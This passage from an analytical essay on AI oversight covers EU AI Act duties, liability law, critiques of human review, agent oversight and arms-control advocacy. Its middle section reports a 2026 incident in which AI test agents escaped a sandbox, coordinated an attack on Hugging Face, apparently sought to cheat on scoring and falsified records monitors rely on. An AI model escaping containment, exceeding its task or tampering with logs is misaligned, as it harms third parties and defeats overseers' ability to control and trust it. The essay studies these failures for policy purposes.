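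Many older systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. A company could launch a hiring program in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. It would have a reason to avoid major improvements, because they would bring the program under the rules. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is.

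The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to support their staff's knowledge and need not guarantee any specific level. Article 26 will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems, but until it applies, the Act requires little of an employer whose recruiters do not understand their software.

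### A duty to oversee and a duty to pay

Oversight duties are meant to prevent harm, while liability determines who pays when prevention fails. A deployer that neglects its oversight duties may be fined, but the money does not go to the person it harmed. Fines that the EU's AI Office imposes, for example, go into the Union's general budget. A company can also supervise its system well and still owe compensation for an accident. The GDPR serves both purposes to some extent, because it also entitles people to compensation for damage that results from a breach.

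Suppose a company buys a delivery robot in 2027. After a software update, the robot no longer recognises people in wheelchairs as obstacles, and it knocks a woman over and breaks her arm. Her chances of compensation depend on the kind of liability she can rely on.

Under fault liability, the injured woman has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. For example, the depot manager may have ignored two reports of near misses, or the manufacturer may have released the update without testing it on wheelchairs. If everyone was careful, her claim fails and she is left with the medical bills, a problem known as the culpability gap.

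Strict liability applies whether or not anyone was careless. Many countries impose it on the keepers of cars. A legislature could do the same for delivery robots, and the woman would then only have to prove that the company's robot had injured her. The company would have to pay even if nobody at the depot could have known about the flaw in the update.

Product liability is a form of strict liability that falls mainly on the manufacturer. The woman would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the engineers were careless. Nohilly writes in *Update transposition of revised product liability regime by 2026* that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. People are surely entitled to expect a robot on the pavement to detect a wheelchair.

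The second half of Nohilly's definition connects the two kinds of duty. A machine that lacks a legally required stop function may be defective for that reason. The victim would still need to show that the missing function contributed to the harm, and a stop button would not have helped the woman if nobody was near enough to press it.

### What the new liability rules cover

The European Union has had product liability rules since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. A new Product Liability Directive settles this by applying no-fault liability to all software, whether separate or built into a device, as Wolf Theiss' *Software, digital products and AI* explains. The directive also covers psychological harm, as LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) reports, and it requires courts to consider how a product's ability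 to keep learning after its release affects its safety. Manufacturers therefore cannot dismiss continued learning as outside their responsibility, which narrows the gap that worried Matthias, at least for compensation.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* says that, after a recent correction to the text, the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December. A robot sold before then remains under the old rules. Baird (2026) found that, with fewer than four months to go, three member states had finished and twelve more had draft legislation. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) recognises that national law may offer other claims, based on contract, fault or a different kind of strict liability, so the woman could sue the depot for negligence as well.

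Product liability offers much less to people who suffer only financial harm from a program. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of certain data, but not a refused loan, a lost job or a suspended benefit. The AI Act's oversight rules were largely written for such decisions, and people harmed by them must usually rely on national fault rules, discrimination law or the GDPR.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped some claimants by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A job applicant who suspects that nobody supervised the program that rejected her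 must still rely on her own country's rules to obtain evidence.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, thinks that oversight rules can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they require. He also argued that, because the rules appear to provide a safeguard, they legitimise flawed systems that a government might otherwise have to abandon. For example, an agency can answer critics of its fraud program by pointing to the caseworkers who make the final decisions, then blame those caseworkers when an innocent family loses its income.

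The experiments on reviewers give Green's first claim a good deal of support, but not for every task. His second claim requires only that the agency take credit for the safeguard without knowing whether the reviewers fail, so it can hold even if they sometimes succeed.

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises this as institutional justification and evaluation of the system, followed by democratic review and approval. Before buying its fraud program, the welfare office would have to explain why a score is suitable for this decision and present evidence that caseworkers can catch its errors. It could not substitute a promise that a person would check for that evidence.

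This puts the burden on the organisation that wants the system, which can still decide against it at that stage, while a caseworker who discovers in the third month that the job is impossible cannot. But an institution's justification can be as perfunctory as a caseworker's click of approval, and a consultant could write one for a program that the office has already decided to buy. Democratic approval also does little to protect unpopular minorities, because voters who think that most claimants cheat may welcome a program that suspends too many of them.

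### What the person is there to do

Green mainly has in mind a person who catches the machine's mistakes. Rebecca Crootof, who compared the definitions of control over weapons, later wrote *Humans in the Loop* (2023) with Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. The paper identifies several other reasons for including a person. The person may take over when the system fails, give reasons that justify a decision, protect the dignity of the people affected, bear the liability, or slow the process down. They may also link the system to its users, symbolically represent human values, or be included to preserve a human job.

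Each role of human oversight needs a different kind of person and a different test. Suppose a mother whose benefits have stopped meets a caseworker who listens carefully, explains the reasons and then mistakenly confirms the suspension. The meeting served her dignity but didn't correct the error. Another caseworker might correct it in two minutes without speaking to her. Article 14 of the AI Act is mostly about correcting errors and stopping failures, whereas the right to express a point of view under Article 22 of the GDPR also serves dignity.

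Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to decide what role the person overseeing a system should serve, and then give that person what the role requires. This answers part of Green's objection, because a person who is bad at catching errors may still be good at explaining decisions. But an office whose reviewers miss most errors could use this as an excuse, claiming afterward that they were there for the sake of dignity. To prevent this, the law could require the office to name the role before it tests anyone. The liability role deserves particular suspicion, because a person who is present only to take the blame is what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

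### Asking for evidence

Lawmakers could also keep human oversight and require proof that it works. Article 14 of the EU AI Act already requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". A regulator could interpret this as requiring the provider to test typical users and report how many planted errors they caught and how many correct outputs they rejected. The deployer would then have to repeat the test with its own staff under their normal workload. If the staff failed, the deployer would have to give them more time, limit the system to easier cases or stop using it.

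Green also asks for empirical evidence about oversight, so making this reply means conceding much of his argument. The remaining disagreement is about when the evidence is due and who judges it. It makes sense to require some of it before adoption, because an organisation that has already dismissed half its caseworkers will find it hard to go back. But a trial before launch cannot show how attentive people will be after a year, so the deployer would have to repeat it. The Commission could address this in its guidelines on applying the high-risk rules, which under the Omnibus must now cover Article 26 as well as Article 14. Technical standards could supply the details, and independent audits could check the results.

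Canada's federal government already requires some justification in advance. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is still in force, covers technology that assists officials as well as technology that replaces them. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by adding a person who clicks "approve", though the same click might take a decision outside Article 22. Before using a system, the department must complete and publish an assessment of its likely impact, which assigns the system to one of four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

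This is closer to Green's proposal than the AI Act is, but departments answer the assessment's questions themselves and need no vote of approval. At the higher levels, the directive also relies on a person having the final say, a remedy that Green distrusts. It binds only federal bodies, so a Canadian whose bank refuses her a loan because of a score would have to look elsewhere for protection.

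## AI agents that act faster than people can review

Canada's directive assumes that there is a single final decision to reserve for a person, but an AI agent's work may not include one. An AI agent is a model that plans and uses software tools over many steps to reach a goal, for example by searching files, running code or sending emails. A council that asks one to clear a backlog of parking appeals may set off several thousand small actions. Any one of these, or several together, could deny somebody a fair hearing.

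### Approving every step

Suppose a company runs 40 agents, and each takes one action a minute, for a total of 19,200 actions in an eight-hour day. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each action, checking them all takes 160 hours, so the company needs 20 full-time reviewers. A single reviewer would have 1.5 seconds per action.

Waiting for approval also slows an agent down. A 50-step task that an agent could finish in two minutes would take 27 minutes if each step waited 30 seconds for approval, even with a reviewer always at the screen. A company using the agent would lose most of what it hoped to gain.

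If the reviewer instead checked a random 1% of the actions, her sample would include at least one step of a harmful five-action chain only about 5% of the time (1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.05). She might well let that step pass, because it can look normal on its own. Looking up a customer's address is normal, and so is sending an email, but together they cause harm if the email gives the address to a stranger.

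According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the AI agents involved carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. One person would need about seven working weeks to read that record once, at a minute per event.

### Setting the terms in advance

In a September 2026 paper on anticipatory oversight, Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing each of an agent's actions defeats the purpose of delegating the work, while reviewing only the overall pattern may reveal harm only after it has happened. They propose that a person set the conditions for the agent's work before it starts, then inspect the results and revise the conditions.

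They call these conditions a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the research leader whose agent handles her correspondence, the agenda would state the agent's purposes, such as answering routine messages. It would set boundaries, perhaps that no unpublished manuscript leaves the institution. It would list considerations for cases the rules don't settle, such as the importance of supervising students. It would also specify when the agent must stop and ask her, for instance when it is uncertain or when its refusals begin to affect mainly one group.

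The considerations express the research leader's distal reasons, meaning her longer-term aims, and no single action may seem to conflict with them. When a fellow researcher asks for a manuscript, the agent has an immediate reason to send it. After half a dozen such requests, confidential work may be circulating more widely than the research leader would accept.

A human secretary would probably already know how much confidentiality matters to their manager. People learn such things through training and conversation, and a manager can ask an employee, "Do you see why this matters?" Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent offers no reliable equivalent, so the manager has to write the reasons down. She can't write them all down at the start, because she will notice some of her expectations only when the agent fails to meet them. The agenda therefore has to allow for exceptions, the agent's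 records must be readable by the person inspecting them and not only by a machine, and the manager's revisions must take effect before the next round of work.

Baum and colleagues adopt Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's idea of a control gap, so their main aim is to keep risk at an acceptable level rather than to find someone to blame. The hardest question therefore comes before launch, when an organisation can still decide not to go ahead. They say an organisation should defer using a high-risk agent that cannot meet the conditions, and they think the record of current agents suggests that the conditions are not yet met.

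Somebody must still answer when harm occurs. According to the paper, the research leader owes an explanation to a student who lost supervision, even if the leader did everything her role required. She might justify the agent's choices, offer an excuse or apologise. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to respond to. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's four authors, replies that the leader had an opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions against that kind of harm. This reply works for explanations, which are easy to give. It would be much less convincing as a ground for punishment, and the paper treats compensation as a separate question.

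Baum and colleagues accept that an organisation could produce tidy agendas and inspection records without controlling anything. They also limit their analysis of responsibility to one person supervising agents in an identifiable setting. This excludes groups of agents that act jointly, although the best-documented failure so far involved more than a thousand agents doing so.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

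In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, with certain safeguards disabled to show the models' full ability. The agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service, got onto the internet, and used login credentials that other people had exposed there. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

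Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but the investigators think the agents attacked mainly to find clues about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it.

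None of the original tasks set by OpenAI's staff told an agent to attack Hugging Face. The instructions said to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that group. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the activity to be persistent, and its training had sometimes rewarded getting around restrictions. Persistence is useful when a task can be done, but here it led the agents to look for ways out of the test environment.

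Later assignments came from other agents. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random had at some point received work that led back to it. The company is easy to connect to the break-in because it chose the test, the models and the number of agents. But the tracing condition requires a person who understood what that combination could produce, and it is harder to tell whether any one employee did.

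### Two weeks of warning

Some people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem early. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert from a monitoring tool linked it to the software test and the agents' improvised message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. OpenAI took the service offline and repaired the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

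OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time about the message board or why it mattered. It also says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

During the attack, the agents went from controlling one part of a machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. But the June alert came two weeks before the break-in, so people had plenty of time to think. At that stage, slow human review was a smaller problem than the lack of a shared understanding between those who had seen the messages and those who led the response.

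Once the attack began, nobody at OpenAI knew enough to stop it. Many agents stopped early on 12 July, but Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI halted the tests only after another alert on 19 July. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research models, but found and shut down one more version on 29 July. A stop button would have been of limited use without a full list of what was running.

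Afterwards, OpenAI answered as a company. It published a detailed account on 26 August and gave the investigators six days on its premises, over a thousand transcripts and access to its researchers. It also set the period they would study and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. By agreement, they did not examine whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI had handled the incident. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why people let the testing continue, which matters more to an outsider judging whether the June advice was reasonable.

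### When to tell the people affected

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and told Hugging Face. It announced this publicly the next day. In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards, even though Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

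OpenAI acted promptly once it knew its agents were involved, but most of the delay came earlier, because it took a week after the attack ended to make that connection. If a duty to notify begins only when a company is certain, the company can delay notification by investigating slowly. The duty could instead begin at reasonable suspicion. A company that tests agents with these abilities could also have to search its own records whenever someone reports an attack by an unidentified agent. Most searches would find nothing, but they would be worthwhile if the one company that does find something can warn the victim several days earlier.

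The agents affected others besides Hugging Face. They used individual users' credentials, entered an account at another service and copied some private data. A user can change a stolen password only after learning that it was stolen. Users need a warning whether or not anyone was at fault, so a company should not have to determine fault before sending one.

### Limits, monitoring, undoing and ownership

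Limits set in advance work as fast as the machine does and let a responsible person contain the damage without predicting each action. How well they work depends on what enforces them. The agents often acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task, yet over 90% of those already established on the message board joined it. Written instructions are still worth having. OpenAI reports preliminary experiments in which the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products cut the tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. But a hundredfold reduction may leave some failures when a company launches tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did.

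Technical barriers do not depend on an agent's cooperation, but they can have holes. The agents escaped through the shared service, which was there for a legitimate purpose. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. A limit on working time does not require anyone to foresee how an agent might escape. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. But it had given them long runs to measure the most they could do, so a strict limit would have made the test less informative, and someone has to weigh that loss against the risk.

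Monitoring can catch what the limits missed. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company designed the comparison after learning what to look for, and people can carry on after a warning, as they did in June. That run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The more important change may be the new procedure, under which staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively dismiss the alert within 30 minutes.

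Such a rule is practical only if false alarms are rare. With 19,200 actions a day, one false alarm per thousand actions would mean about 19 false alarms a day. Investigating them could take nearly ten hours at half an hour each. Staff who must pause the work that often will soon want a less sensitive monitor.

The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had made the record misrepresent what happened. These were small, obvious tests, and the investigators could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding. The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, mostly using one of the two models involved in the incident. Those agents made errors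 that took the investigators some time to notice. A person who uses agents to oversee other agents also needs a way to check the overseeing agents.

Reversible actions let a responsible person correct mistakes after finding them. The research leader's agent could hold each outgoing email for an hour, and a company could keep copies of any database its agents may change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent could reach both the main data and the recovery data, so one failure could destroy both. Backups therefore need to be stored where the agent can't reach them. Backups don't help once private data has leaked, because restoring a copy doesn't undo the disclosure. Restoring a system can also restore the conditions for the next failure. OpenAI's rebuilt service erased the agents' old messages, but the agents had a new message board within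 days.

When an AI agent has a named owner, other people know whom to ask about it and whom to warn. But Jarmak would "assign responsibility only where control exists", and distinguishes a review that records a rejection from one that stops the work. To have control, an agent's owner would need the authority to halt it, information about what it is doing, tools that carry out the order, and enough time to use them. If a company names an owner who lacks these, that person will be blamed for actions they couldn't control.

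The people who responded on 27 June had time and some of the information. They had seen the message board, but perhaps not the reports from May that would have made it look more serious. Their authority is unclear, because OpenAI says only that they "advised", and it now plans to specify who may pause or end such work. Their tools were probably inadequate too, since the company is still developing a way to halt tests quickly across the organisation. Punishing them would do little to fix these problems. If OpenAI carries out its plans, their successors will be in a better position, and it would then be fairer to hold them responsible for letting a run continue.

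## How civil society, industry and academia help set the rules

The OpenAI staff who responded to the alert on 27 June were working within earlier decisions about how persistent the model should be, how long it could run and who could stop it. Hugging Face and its users had no say in those decisions but bore some of the consequences. Outsiders who want to influence such decisions have to act before the system runs, and usually before anyone knows what will go wrong.

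### Why outsiders should come in early

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, so many jobs and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the early years of motoring, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

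The welfare office faces the same dilemma. Before it signs the contract for its fraud program, it can freely turn the program down, but it doesn't know which families the program will treat badly. By the time it knows, it may no longer have the staff to go back to working without the program.

Collingridge advised people to keep their decisions easy to reverse, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. The office could sign a one-year contract, for example, and keep enough caseworkers to process claims without the program. This is good advice for anyone who wants meaningful control, because an office that cannot function without a program doesn't really control it. But reversibility costs money, and whoever has to justify paying for idle capacity will be under pressure to cut it.

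Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed a fuller approach in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). A maker of delivery robots could apply its four parts as follows. Anticipation means asking what might happen, for example when a robot and a wheelchair meet on a narrow pavement. Reflection means the engineers examine their own assumptions, such as the idea that pavements are free for companies to use. Inclusion means bringing wheelchair users into the discussion. Responsiveness means changing the robot, or dropping it, because of what they say.

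Responsiveness is the hardest part, because the other three can happen without changing the product. The framework drew on a project that did change. British researchers planned to spray water from a hose hung from a balloon about a kilometre up, as a step towards finding out whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. In 2011 a review panel asked them to do more work on the wider implications and on what the public thought, and the funder postponed the test. The researchers cancelled it the following year, partly because of a dispute over a patent application. The panel had influence because a public funder could withhold the money, but a company that pays for its own robots faces no such panel unless a law creates one.

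Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions whether anyone steers technology as much as such frameworks assume. In *The Coevolution* (2020), he argues that people and technology shape each other's evolution, and he criticises "digital creationism", the belief that machines are simply what their designers intended. On this view, an engineer is more like a source of mutations. Some products spread because people adapt to them, and their new habits then determine which products succeed next.

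Lee's account fits the spread of smartphones better than the purchase of a missile, which a small number of identifiable officials approve. Even where it fits, it leaves room for people to influence technology. A species evolves without a plan but still responds to its surroundings, and a product's surroundings include laws, boycotts and purchasing rules. Lee's argument is, however, a reason not to rely on one good decision at the design stage. If users will change how they use a fraud program, the people who advised on its design need to review it again later.

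### What campaigners contribute to a treaty

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, began its public work in 2013, which was early by the standards of arms control. Its members' best-known contribution is the concept of "meaningful human control", which one of them, Article 36, put forward before states had held any UN meeting on autonomous weapons.

Campaigners also propose wording. In January 2026 the chair of the Geneva expert group consulted the observers, who include campaign groups, international organisations and states outside the weapons convention. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports their requests without saying who made them. Some wanted a ban on systems that target people. Some wanted the draft to require legal reviews, testing and training rather than only recommend them. Others objected to a clause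 that would let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair said the clause came from the treaty on cluster munitions. One participant replied that the clause left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties.

This last exchange shows how specialists can help diplomats who cover several treaties at once. Such a diplomat may accept a borrowed clause because it looks familiar, and a specialist may remember the part that is missing.

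Civil society also contributes expertise on procedure. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reminded states that Article 8 of the convention offers a way round a deadlocked conference. A state can write to the UN Secretary-General to propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, he must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September 2026 would have been enough. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus, so an opponent could probably attend the conference and block the protocol.

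Finally, campaigners apply pressure, partly by publishing lists of which states support what. At the start of the expert group's session in March 2026, just over 40 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that the number had risen to more than 70 by the end of the week, after a group of African states and others joined. A public count makes it easier for a small country to join and more awkward for a large one to claim that few states are interested.

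### How the landmine campaign differed

Campaigners often compare their work with the ban on anti-personnel mines. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In 1996 the parties to the same weapons convention tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing states to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban made outside the convention and its consensus rule. In December 1997, 122 states signed it.

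After the November 2026 conference failed to open treaty negotiations, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called on dissatisfied states to "take the issue elsewhere". The head of the Norwegian Red Cross had already urged Norway to help prepare a parallel process.

The campaign against landmines had clearer evidence of harm than the campaign against autonomous weapons has. Surgeons and mine-clearance teams could show governments the people mines had injured, and nobody doubted that a mine was responsible. When a drone kills a civilian, outsiders often cannot tell whether a person chose the target. The Future of Life Institute states that autonomous weapons are already killing innocent civilians, which may well be true but is much harder to prove in a particular case. Campaigners against these weapons therefore rely more on arguments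 about what might happen. They also have to persuade armies that expect large benefits from the weapons, whereas by the 1990s many generals thought they could manage without anti-personnel mines.

A treaty made only by willing states also has limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. The ban still changed what most countries buy and use.

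### How much influence can be shown

The best evidence of campaigners' influence is the change in vocabulary. A version of Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" has remained in the drafts, although states might have found another phrase without help. It is much harder to show that any army has altered a weapon because of the campaign.

For the January consultation, we can compare the observers' requests with the later text. Some participants wanted the draft to restore earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability. The July draft included all three words, so the request may have worked, although some states probably wanted them too. By September the words had been removed again. One delegation asked for oversight of how companies and armies develop these weapons, but the final report dropped its references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch.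 Stop Killer Robots complained in August that states still had not addressed a ban on weapons that target people.

Outsiders may have helped add wording to a draft that a few determined states could then remove. That is less influence than the campaign's publicity suggests, but it may still be worth having because the next negotiators can try to restore the deleted wording.

### The dispute over who may speak

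Campaigners' influence also depends on being able to take part in meetings. In a UNODA (2025) document, states parties say that observers, including civil society, make an "essential contribution" to the convention and helped to create it. Russia has tried for years to restrict them. In 2023 it argued that observers should speak only in informal sessions (Varella and Acheson, 2023, *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*). The 2024 annual meeting took place entirely in informal mode after similar objections, and the 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes.

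The dispute returned just before the November 2026 conference. Løvold (2026), a treaty supporter writing from Geneva, reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that two smaller meetings on 12 and 13 November ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would let them proceed only if observers spoke in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". The whole segment would stop if any state party complained that an observer had broken these conditions.

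According to Løvold, Russia's real target was the European Union, which has observer status and had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and others argued that the conditions would take away the conference president's powers. The United States, which opposed a binding treaty, also objected to the conditions.

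Russia's argument was partly sound. All 27 EU members belong to the convention and can speak for themselves, so the same governments sometimes get a second turn when the EU makes a statement. But this would at most justify a limit on the EU. Under Russia's conditions, one state's complaint about an EU diplomat could also have stopped the Red Cross and a group of drone victims from speaking.

The main conference opened on 16 November and stopped before noon. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that the president was still looking for a solution six hours later and that the discussions would continue behind closed doors. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own weapons. Russia's tactic used up time in a five-day conference that needed every state's agreement.

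In March the expert group had already held informal consultations without civil society on two evenings. Campaigners can send suggestions before such a meeting and criticise its results afterwards, but they can't correct a misleading claim while delegates are discussing it or tell the public which government deleted a clause. Some private bargaining is probably necessary, since diplomats rarely offer concessions in front of an audience. But the chair could afterwards publish each change with the reason for it, as he partly did when he explained his edits on 3 September.

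### Who writes the technical standards

Little-known standards committees will decide much of what "effective" human oversight means in practice under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for high-risk systems. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, divides the work among groups of experts, most of whom come through national bodies such as Germany's DIN. The national bodies then comment and vote on each draft. If the Commission approves the finished standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider who follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

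A provider may ignore the standard but must then show compliance in some other way, so most companies will prefer to follow it. If the standard requires providers to test whether users catch planted errors, somebody has to choose a pass rate and so decide how many wrongly refused loans or suspended benefits are acceptable. That is a moral and political decision as well as an engineering one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's worry that engineers may set the standard by which others judge them applies here.

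Companies have good reasons to take part, and a standard written without people who build such systems would probably be useless. The difficulty is balancing them with other groups. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the JTC 21 members it had identified came from companies or consultancies, and far fewer came from civil society. The group is critical of the process, but its finding is unsurprising given the cost of taking part.

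Suppose a charity for benefit claimants sends one employee to a day of meetings about a new standard every fortnight, and she needs another day to read the drafts. At a hypothetical €300 a day, those 52 days would cost the charity €15,600 a year before travel. The work may take several years, and the charity's members may never learn that the standard exists. A large software company can easily afford the same amount, and can recover it if the final text suits its products.

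The EU pays for some organisations to represent consumers and workers in standardisation, where they can attend and comment but can't vote on the final text. Even reading standards has been difficult, because the organisations that write them sell copies. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public should have free access to several standards, mainly on toy safety, because they form part of EU law. The same reasoning would presumably cover the AI standards once the Commission has accepted them, but by then the drafting is over. Paying an independent expert to attend for a charity would do more good than free access at that stage, and would cost little compared with the Commission's other spending on AI.

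### Two citizens' juries on explanations

Ordinary citizens can advise on some of these choices if they have enough time and information. In 2019 a patient safety research centre in Manchester and the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, held two citizens' juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, on whether automated decisions should come with explanations. The organisers chose 18 people for each jury to reflect a mix of the population. Over five days the jurors heard from experts, questioned them and discussed four cases: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, choosing job applicants, and deciding which offenders should go to a rehabilitation programme instead of court.

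In each case the jurors had to weigh accuracy against explanation, because the most accurate of the imaginary systems could not provide reasons for its decisions. They generally preferred accuracy in the two medical cases, but thought explanations mattered at least as much in recruitment and criminal justice. They reasoned that a stroke patient mainly wants the right treatment, while a rejected applicant may want to know what to improve or whether the decision was unfair.

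The regulator used the results in guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The guidance, published in 2020, tells organisations to consider the context when they decide what to explain. It is hard to know how much of this came from the jurors, because the regulator also consulted companies, and its staff may well have already believed that hospitals and employers need different rules. The guidance is advisory, so employers can disregard it as long as they meet their legal duties in some other way.

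The jurors' conclusions show what people think after a week's consideration, which an opinion poll cannot do, though thirty-six people can't tell us what the whole country thinks. Their conclusions also depend on the question they were asked. Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, argues that for many decisions a program that people can understand is about as accurate as one that they can't. If she is right, the organisers asked the jurors to choose between accuracy and being able to understand the program, when that choice is often unnecessary. A jury that could change the question might have asked for a system with both.

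Who takes part also matters. The widower whose wife died after the hospital's program put her near the bottom of the list might care more about explanations than a healthy juror would. A jury of the general public should hear from people like him but not consist only of them, since future patients also have an interest in accuracy.

### Companies that limit military use

Companies can also restrict what customers do with their products. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the US military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles, which included a promise not to develop weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people.

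In February 2025 Google removed this promise. Its revised principles refer to appropriate human oversight and widely accepted principles of international law, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI. Google had made the promise under pressure from its employees, but it was free to withdraw it when its leaders' views changed, and outsiders who had relied on it could do nothing.

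Anthropic's terms of use for its AI model Claude prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. According to Varella, the US defence department pressed the company in early 2026 to change these terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the most capable AI systems were not reliable enough to power such weapons and that the necessary oversight did not yet exist. When the company refused to change the terms, the government designated it a "supply chain risk".

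Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. According to Varella, it says OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This sounds like Anthropic's limit, but it applies only where one of those rules requires human control, and the department can change its own policy. At the expert group's session that March, American diplomats refused to accept "human control" in the draft and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

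Anthropic's limit on weapons covered only those that act without human oversight, so a program that suggests targets for an officer to approve in 20 seconds might comply with it. Varella reports that the US military kept using Claude in its war on Iran despite the dispute. A model's supplier may also know little about how soldiers use it in secret operations.

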